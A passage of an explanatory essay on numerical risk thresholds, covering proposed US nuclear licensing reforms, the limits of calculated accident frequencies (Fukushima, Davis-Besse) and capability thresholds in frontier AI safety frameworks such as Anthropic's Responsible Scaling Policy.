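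Some of the guidance is unfinished. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide on acceptable risk measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), with comments due by 21 September. The NRC also reissued its guide to PRA quality for reactors not cooled by ordinary water as a trial version, to test the remaining technical issues on actual applications. The first trial had ended in May 2024. The NRC followed the same order for the existing plants, setting limits on risk six years before it published a guide to PRA quality, but those plants had decades of operating experience.

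### The proposals of July and September 2026

Work on Part 53 began long before Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The order directed the NRC to revise all its regulations and to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on credible, realistic risks.

The NRC's main response on reactor licensing was a 553-page proposal at the start of July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to Part 50, and a draft guide would attach numbers to them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has reviewed reactors since the 1950s, describes the numbers in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

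| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design-basis event | Traditional pessimistic methods |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, with checks on uncertainty and defense in depth |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

In 1959, AEC reviewers decided by judgment which accidents were credible. The draft guide would define "credible" by a numerical cut-off and some qualitative tests. For the first two categories, the applicant must use the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. An event with a best estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would therefore be a design-basis event. Poor data widens the range, so it would tend to put an event in a stricter category.

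The committee called the approach viable but found several problems. The approach uses the frequency of the event that starts an accident, whereas an existing industry method for advanced reactors uses the frequency of the whole accident sequence, with different cut-offs. The committee also suggested limiting the consequences allowed within each category. The draft guide treats compliance with Part 50 as proof of adequate defense in depth. The committee accepted this for the large water-cooled reactors that Part 50 was written for, but not automatically for new designs with little operating experience.

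A second change would let owners make some plant changes without asking the NRC first, if PRA results justified them. According to the committee, each plant change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the large early release frequency. The plant's total frequencies would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, respectively. The owner in the earlier example would still need approval for its eight days of maintenance, since 3 × 10⁻⁶ is six times the limit. But on these figures alone, a plant with a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 120 changes just under the limit before its total reached 10⁻⁴. Each change would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins, but the owner would be the first to judge whether it did.

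The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the general design criteria by giving a justification, without seeking a formal exemption. It would also let them replace existing acceptance limits with risk-informed alternatives. The NRC estimates that the full proposal, which contains many other provisions, would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

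Site requirements would depend on the dose a person at the plant's boundary would receive if safety equipment failed widely in a severe external event, such as an earthquake. Reactors with a dose below 25 rem would face lighter requirements. This is a deterministic test, and in some ways it returns to Teller's approach of asking what happens when the protections do not work. The committee noticed that the draft guidance left unclear whether applicants had to count a surge of power that the control rods fail to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could do far more harm than a loss of cooling.

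The September proposal covers rules that are less closely related than those in the July package. According to gHale, the changes include earthquake requirements that vary more with risk, more flexible licensing of control-room staff, reduced routine reporting, and a new process for imposing requirements on existing plants. The comment period was 45 days for the July package and 30 days for the September proposal. Both were still proposals in September 2026.

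### The charge that reform weakens safety

Guerra and Khlaaf, two specialists in safety-critical systems, criticised the order in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that the government is weakening established nuclear safety practice to get electricity to AI data centres quickly. They do not object to PRA, which they count among the foundations of civilian nuclear safety. They wrote before the NRC finished Part 53 or published the 2026 proposals, so their report is better evidence about the order and the pressure behind it than about the rules that followed.

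Much of Guerra and Khlaaf's criticism concerns radiation protection. Regulators generally assume cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and require plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The order directed the NRC to reconsider both the assumption and the requirement. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the proportional model, and that the order offers no tested replacement.

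They also argue that a change in the dose model could distort PRA results. Suppose an accident gives a million people 10 millisieverts each, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. At the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the proportional model predicts about 500 deaths, while a model that assumes no harm below 100 millisieverts predicts none. The reactor and its core damage frequency are the same in both cases, but the second model would make expensive protection against releases look much less worthwhile.

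The NRC shows some sign of moving in this direction. K&L Gates reports that the NRC removed an ALARA-based requirement from the final version of Part 53, saying that a reference to its general radiation rules was enough. Those rules have long included an ALARA requirement, so the deletion matters little unless the NRC removes that requirement too.

Guerra and Khlaaf's other objections concern the time allowed for reviews and the NRC's independence. The order requires a final decision on any new reactor application within 18 months, even for a design with no safety record. A separate order of February 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has responded to the general concern about independence by writing that independence does not mean isolation.

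The NRC defends the July proposal as the product of decades of experience, including earlier attempts at modernisation, and says its technical experts vetted the changes. It also acknowledges that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order. The advisory committee supports the proposal "at a high level" and agrees that small reactors with less radioactive material need not meet every requirement written for large ones. It points out that risk assessment is much more mature than when the NRC first let owners make changes on their own.

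The committee's support is good evidence against the view that the numerical thresholds are unsafe in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the package as a whole, because the committee concentrated on five topics and the order had directed the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and send it only novel or noteworthy issues. The committee comes close to agreeing with the critics about speed. It warned that making such broad changes so quickly could lead to contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements could unintentionally create vulnerabilities. The public had 120 days to comment on Part 53, and less than half as long for the July package.

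Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC expects an owner to use risk analysis to find where requirements should be stricter, as well as where they can be relaxed. The July proposal adds some requirements for fuel that breaks up in an accident, but most of its provisions relax or remove existing ones. This may be because the old rules were too strict in most places, or because the NRC looked harder for rules to cut than for hazards that the rules miss.

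## How far calculated accident frequencies can be trusted

The NRC has proposed a core damage frequency limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for changes that owners make on their own. Nobody can check a frequency that small by running reactors and waiting for accidents. Even the looser benchmark of 10⁻⁴ a year can't be checked this way.

### Three divided by the number of reactor-years

Suppose core damage happens at a constant frequency f. The chance of no core damage in N reactor-years is then e^(−fN). If a fleet has run for N reactor-years without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on f is the frequency at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

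e^(−fN) = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/N

Showing that the frequency is below 10⁻⁴ a year requires an N of about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and its owners would have replaced every plant by then, probably several times. One accident during that period would raise the bound to about 4.7/N and the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

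The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for the 47 years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. Those 4,700 or so reactor-years give an upper bound on the frequency of core melts of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, six times the benchmark. Starting the count just after an accident also makes the record look better than it would otherwise.

Countries with fewer reactors have even less operating experience to support a claim that accidents are rare. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) examines India's safety record, which the country's prime minister had called "impeccable". India's 394 reactor-years without a major accident justified only about 33 percent confidence that such accidents happened less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. Raju points out that Rasmussen's team had made a similar mistake in WASH-1400. The team called 200 reactor-years without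 a fuel melt "significant", but that record gives an upper bound of only one in 67 reactor-years, far above the team's estimate of one in 20,000.

Experience can refute a low estimate much faster than it can confirm one. Raju gives the example of Boeing, which estimated that the batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, about 0.005 such events would be expected in the first 52,000 hours, but there were two.

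### Evidence from components and near misses

The same arithmetic works better for individual components. A hundred starts without a failure show that a generator fails to start less than 3 percent of the time, and 200 generators tested monthly provide 2,400 starts a year. Counting failures can also show that an estimate was too optimistic. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that General Electric's backup system for shutting down its reactors was much less reliable in practice than in the risk studies.

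Component data can't show how failures combine in a real plant, so analysts also study near misses. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes an NRC study that screened 19,400 reports of events between 1969 and 1979 and picked out 52 as significant. Such studies take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. Three Mile Island ranked first, at 100 percent, and the Browns Ferry fire second. The study gave analysts 52 events to learn from in a period with only one American core melt.

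The industry's own estimates for the same events were much lower. They averaged 12 percent of the NRC's for the top ten and were less than 1 percent for the Browns Ferry fire. Lochbaum then compared estimates for ten serious violations since 2000. The industry's averaged 13 percent of the NRC's, and Lochbaum concluded that the gap had barely narrowed.

His own figures suggest more progress than that. The older average includes Three Mile Island, on which both sides agreed because the core had melted. Without that accident, the industry's older figures averaged about 2 percent of the NRC's, so the gap shrank from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, so his sample favours cases where the NRC's estimate was high. Still, an eightfold difference over the same event is large, and owners have an interest in the lower number.

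### NUREG-1150

The NRC revisited WASH-1400 in *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990). Bartel writes that the analysts had over 15 years of new data from research and operating plants, and that their results were similar to the 1975 results but showed plants to be somewhat safer.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes some of the figures. For accidents that start inside the plant, the core damage frequency was 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year at Surry and 6 × 10⁻⁵ at Sequoyah. The two boiling-water reactors, one of them at Peach Bottom, had frequencies about ten times lower. WASH-1400 had given about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Surry and Peach Bottom together.

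The agreement is encouraging because new failure data could have overturned the old result and did not. But it is weaker evidence that both studies were right, because both relied on event trees and fault trees, and an accident that neither team thought of would be missing from both totals.

### Observed and calculated core melts

Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012. They were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the rate was about one per 1,900 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as a single accident, the rate is about one per 2,500.

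Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. Their rate would mean about four accidents over Raju's 15,247 reactor-years, so some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a core melt.

Manufacturers' figures for newer designs are far lower. Areva calculated 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ a year for its European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), and Westinghouse calculated 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. At the EPR's rate, 15,247 reactor-years should have produced about 0.01 core melts. Raju estimates a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is as low as Areva's figure, and concludes that the PRA method is seriously flawed.

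None of the eight reactors was an EPR, however. Raju tries to allow for this by letting the accident rate fall as the industry gains experience, and the probability is still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But he assumes safety has improved by at most a factor of 50. Even with that much improvement, a rate that fits eight accidents would now be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, roughly 60 times Areva's figure. His assumption therefore nearly rules out the EPR figure before he uses any data. His objection to the two decimal places is more convincing, because confirming Areva's number by counting would take more than four million accident-free reactor-years.

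A fairer test would compare the accident record with calculations for the reactors that produced it. National Geographic's *Nuclear Crisis in Japan* cites a 2004 International Atomic Energy Agency estimate that older plants would average one core accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 420 such reactors would have an accident about every 24 years. The article treats this as a good match for the record because Fukushima came some 30 years after Three Mile Island, but the comparison leaves out Chernobyl.

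At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, about 1.5 accidents would be expected over Raju's 15,247 reactor-years. There were three if only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, and the chance of at least three at that rate is about 20 percent. Adding Greifswald and the two accidents at Saint-Laurent makes six, which lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. However, the first Saint-Laurent accident melted only 50 kilograms of fuel, and some PRAs might not class that as core damage. The record suggests that the calculated frequencies for older reactors were too low by a factor of perhaps two to four, a far smaller error than Raju's comparison with new designs implies.

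*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found a larger gap when it compared calculated risks with 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009. Events that cost more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as calculated. But the 99 events happened at several kinds of nuclear facility, and a plant can suffer very expensive damage without a core melt.

George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started a project in 2013 to answer such comparisons. Siu and colleagues, who wrote the resulting guide, report his concern that the critics' statistics were oversimplified. His concern is reasonable, because a worldwide average mixes very different designs and sites. But it doesn't show that the calculated figure for any particular plant is right, and no single plant will ever run long enough to test its figure against its own accident record.

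Raju also asks why suppliers refused to accept liability for accidents in India if they believed their own figures. At a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, even $200 billion of damage, one estimate for Fukushima, gives an expected cost of about $20,000 a year. The refusal suggests that suppliers were unwilling to risk much money on the calculation. It does not prove that they privately expected more accidents, because insurers charge more than the expected cost to cover a loss that could bankrupt them.

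### Fukushima

The emergency power supply at Fukushima Daiichi worked after the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011, but it began to fail when the tsunami arrived, and three reactor cores melted. Both the earthquake and the tsunami exceeded what the site's designers had planned for, according to *"What—Me Worry?" "Why So Serious?"* (Gallucci, 2012). The accident was therefore a failure of the deterministic approach as well as a challenge to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

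The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju uses this example to show that ignoring common causes of failure can make an estimate much too low. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

An analyst who had considered a wave that could reach the generators would not have multiplied those probabilities. The chance of losing the generators would have been close to the chance of the wave, so the analyst would have needed to know how often waves of different heights reached the site. Historical records alone can't show this for rare waves. By the 3/N rule, it would take about 30,000 years of records without a wave over a certain height to show that one comes less often than once in 10,000 years. Geological evidence and earthquake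 models can help, but Raju is right that estimates for extreme natural events are crude. Better data on diesel engines would have done little to reduce this uncertainty.

Critics also complained that PRAs had not predicted the Fukushima accident. Apostolakis thought, with some justification, that they misunderstood what the models were for. A PRA does not forecast which accident will come next, and analysts had treated a loss of all power as a major danger since 1975. But a PRA that includes blackouts and omits a common cause of them will still give too low a frequency. Frequencies are also usually calculated per reactor, so they do not show how often one event will damage several reactors together, and such damage makes an emergency much harder to manage.

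### Davis-Besse

The NRC had a risk estimate when it let the damaged Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio keep running. In 2001, inspectors at similar plants found cracks in the tubes that carry control rod equipment through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC asked owners to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

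According to GAO, NRC staff concluded in September that the plant failed four of the five safety principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the agency later drafted an order to shut it down. It then agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. Its estimate multiplied the yearly frequency of a tube breaking off by the probability that core damage would follow:

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year

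For the extra seven weeks, this came to a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC rounded down to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in leaking water had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC's calculation had left out corrosion because its staff thought the hot water would flash into steam and leave a harmless dry powder. An industry research institute had published tests in 1998 showing that the acid could corrode hot steel quickly, and French plants had already dealt with the problem.

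How close the lining came to bursting is uncertain. An early calculation found that it could have held twice the normal operating pressure of 2,185 pounds per square inch. In two later tests on a spare lid, the lining burst at 2,700 in one and at 2,000 in the other.

Even without corrosion, the estimate was more than five times the limit of 10⁻⁵ a year in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC (2004) replied that it was "not factually correct" to say the estimate exceeded accepted levels. Its officials told GAO that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. But GAO found that the seven-week figure was also ten times too high under another NRC guideline, for temporary changes.

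GAO could not determine how much the estimate influenced the decision. Some officials relied on it, while another said he had ignored it. The NRC's inspector general thought the agency had mainly wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, which the NRC denied. The case is good evidence that a PRA can miss the most important danger. It does not show that following the estimate was the mistake, because the NRC would have ordered the shutdown if it had applied its own limit to that flawed estimate.

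### Human error and design mistakes

Lochbaum argued in 2000 that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) greatly understated human error. He cited a study by a government laboratory in Idaho that found human performance accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk in PRAs but, on average, over 90 percent of the importance of 20 actual events.

These percentages measure different things. The first is a share of all the accidents in a model, and the second comes from a small number of events in which something had already gone wrong. PRAs also include some human errors. In the NRC's model of Davis-Besse, an operator's mistake accounts for about 40 percent of the chance that a medium-sized leak leads to core damage. The Idaho researchers' more serious finding was that PRAs did not deal well with hidden errors, such as a maintenance mistake that nobody discovers until an emergency.

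Lochbaum also objected that PRAs assumed plants had no design errors, although owners had reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, accepted in 1999 that this was "a recognized weakness". He argued that analysts could not treat design errors probabilistically because they were blunders rather than random events.

His reply is only partly convincing. A particular pump either has a design error or doesn't, but an analyst who doesn't know which can still use the rate at which owners find such errors. It is much harder to estimate how many of the undiscovered errors would disable a safety system in an accident.

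### Five conditions for relying on a number

These cases suggest five conditions that a calculated accident frequency should meet before a regulator relies on it.

1. The failure data should come from similar equipment in similar use. NUREG-1150 had many more years of reactor experience to draw on than WASH-1400, which had borrowed some failure rates from other industries. The data must also cover the step that matters. FirstEnergy knew of 16 leaking tubes in about 15 reactor-years at five similar plants, but it had to use models of crack growth to estimate how often a leaking tube would break off.

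2. The list of scenarios should be reasonably complete, which means that people have searched for omissions, including at other plants and abroad. Davis-Besse's list lacked corrosion. FirstEnergy had also left out the four tubes at the centre of the lid because a contractor's analysis suggested they were not susceptible to the dangerous kind of crack. Inspectors later found cracks right through three of them.

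3. The model should include dependence between failures. At Fukushima, one wave disabled 12 generators that a careless analyst might have treated as independent.

4. Independent reviewers should check the work against a common quality standard. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri used the same Westinghouse design, but Lochbaum found that their owners disagreed by a factor of 20 about how likely a small pipe break was to lead to core damage. This was before the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200, and owners did not even use the same definition of core damage.

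5. The analyst should state the uncertainty, and officials should use it in the decision. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy estimated the frequency of a broken tube at 2.6 × 10⁻³ a year. NRC staff first got 3.4 × 10⁻² and then reduced it to 2 × 10⁻². These inputs give increases in core damage frequency from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, on both sides of the 10⁻⁵ limit. The NRC performed no uncertainty analysis, and GAO's consultants thought one would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

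Meeting all five would give officials some reason to expect that the error in a number is modest, but it would not prove the number right. How much error they can accept depends on how they plan to use the number.

### Comparing designs and meeting a limit

Choosing between two designs usually requires less accurate numbers than showing that either one meets a fixed limit. In the earlier example of two identical generators, with a tenth of their failures shared, the plant loses all power 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. If buying generators of two different makes cut the shared fraction to a fiftieth, the frequency would fall to 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

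Suppose the analyst was wrong about the grid, and it fails twice as often as estimated. The frequencies rise to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Using different makes still lowers the frequency by the same ratio, so the advice to buy them is still sound. But if a regulator had set a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, the plant with different makes would have passed with the first estimate and failed with the second.

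An error that affects only one design does not cancel in this way. If the two makes of generator share a contaminated fuel tank, most of their advantage may disappear. Comparisons between a familiar reactor and a new type are especially vulnerable to such errors. Calculated risks can also differ because different analysts produced them, even when the plants do not, as at Wolf Creek and Callaway.

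The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse compared the plant with cracked tubes to the same plant without them. Most errors in the model of the emergency pumps would have affected both sides of the comparison. But the estimate left out the corrosion that the cracks caused, so it made only the damaged plant look safer than it was.

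## Capability thresholds in frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six that had not. Each company wrote its own framework and can revise it. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most set capability thresholds and attach safeguards to them.

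### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A developer begins with a threat scenario, which describes how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe or how the model could cause one by itself. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree might want to make a known biological weapon. Published papers may describe much of the work, but the person lacks the experience to notice when a step has gone wrong and fix it. A model that could help them do this would remove that obstacle.

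Few companies publish detailed scenarios. Stelling and colleagues found concrete ones only in the frameworks of Meta and xAI. They also found almost no commitment by any company to look for kinds of risk not already on its list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

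The developer then decides what level of ability would make the scenario a serious concern. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the first threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly".

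Developers cannot directly test whether a model would enable a novice to build a weapon, so they use capability evaluations as a substitute. These include written questions about laboratory work, tasks that the model attempts alone, and trials in which volunteers plan a project with or without its help. A careless evaluation can underestimate a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

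A model may also improve between tests, so the developer needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured this margin in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and wanted the tests to flag any model within a factor of six of the threshold. A model just outside that range could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the factor of six because it could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold. It switched to informal estimates of how much further training would improve the test results.

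If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its safeguards for this threshold ASL-3 protections, after its earlier scale of AI Safety Levels. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, check users' requests and the model's answers. Staff and outside testers look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

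At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose the risk anyway. For many other companies, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final say.

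### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it had done for earlier models but could not do for Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model could give dangerous help with weapons.

One piece of evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, while an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

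Opus 4 was therefore below the lower figure, but not by enough to be reassuring. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and using opposite ends of those ranges gives an improvement of between 1.3 and 6.3 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, improved scores by 1.7 times, and Anthropic kept it under the older safeguards.

Anthropic derived the two limits from a rough rate of terrorist attacks and the damage a biological attack might do. An estimate of probability therefore influenced the decision, much as one had influenced the AEC's use of "credible", although the threshold did not include a probability.

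Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat required many people to have unguarded access to the model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. This is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

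Acting on a mere possibility was also fairly easy in this case, because Anthropic could still sell the model and the main drawback for users was that the filters blocked some harmless questions. It is much harder for a company to be equally cautious when the required response is to stop development.

### The February 2026 rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy without this unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

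Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, those others would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or close to having one, has contained the catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise would require a delay in a close race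 between companies with uneven safeguards, which is roughly the case that worries people most.

However, the old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The February rewrite made that exception the general approach.

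Anthropic remains free to hold models back, and it has done so. Earlier in 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and instead offered it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. None of the four thresholds in the July policy concerns cyberattacks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can also end this pause at its own discretion.

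### A biological threshold in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's latest models have crossed the first biological threshold, which the company's system cards call CB-1. The next, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team developing such a weapon could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. There are perhaps only hundreds of these specialists.

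Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two forms of one Anthropic model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. In the model's *System Card*, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of the CB-2 threshold. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

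It reached the same conclusion about version 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the system card's results. Participants used the model in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

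Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but objects that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have shown that it had. This is a serious gap, because a capability threshold is supposed to be set in advance. Anthropic described the threshold in advance, but readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or 7 would have met it.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for a threshold because it was uncertain whether the threshold had been crossed. In 2026 it was uncertain about CB-2 but did not treat it as crossed. The company may have been less uncertain the second time. The choice also had smaller consequences, because Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is mainly to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security that could stop well-resourced attackers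 from stealing the weights.

### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. They worry that progress could become too fast for anyone to test new models properly.

| Company and version | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Detailed logging of AI development, security research, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports |
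| OpenAI, 2025 | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until suitable safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI has accelerated AI development substantially beyond its historical rate | Stronger protection of the model's weights, at a specified security level |

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the speed of progress, is demanding. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make models nine times more capable in a year, measured in effective compute, then two normal years bring an 81-fold gain, and doubling the speed means achieving that gain in one year. On a similar baseline, a company progressing at exactly this pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far short of OpenAI's.

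These numbers make the thresholds more precise but not easy to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the new threshold in April and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count as meeting the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

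Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a 10 November amendment to its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for version 5.2, it had judged, again with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

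Five days before the amendment, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published its own assessment of the July evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic should have said that version 5.2 met the threshold, cites a METR estimate of about 1.9 times, with 3 as a possibility. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

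A good argument for acting on expectations is that by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept private. The company also wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, so the decision did not immediately lead to a specified response.

### Numbers in the twelve frameworks

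Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 10 percent on a criterion means that the company barely acknowledged it. Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Scores were especially low on criteria that called for numbers.

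| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Describes in words the most harm the company will accept | Highest score 75 percent (Meta) |
| States that limit as a probability and a severity | No score above 10 percent |
| Gives capability thresholds in numbers | Eight of twelve companies at 10 percent or less |
| Gives a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | No score above 10 percent |
| Shows that the safeguards keep risk below the accepted limit | Highest score 50 percent (Google DeepMind) |

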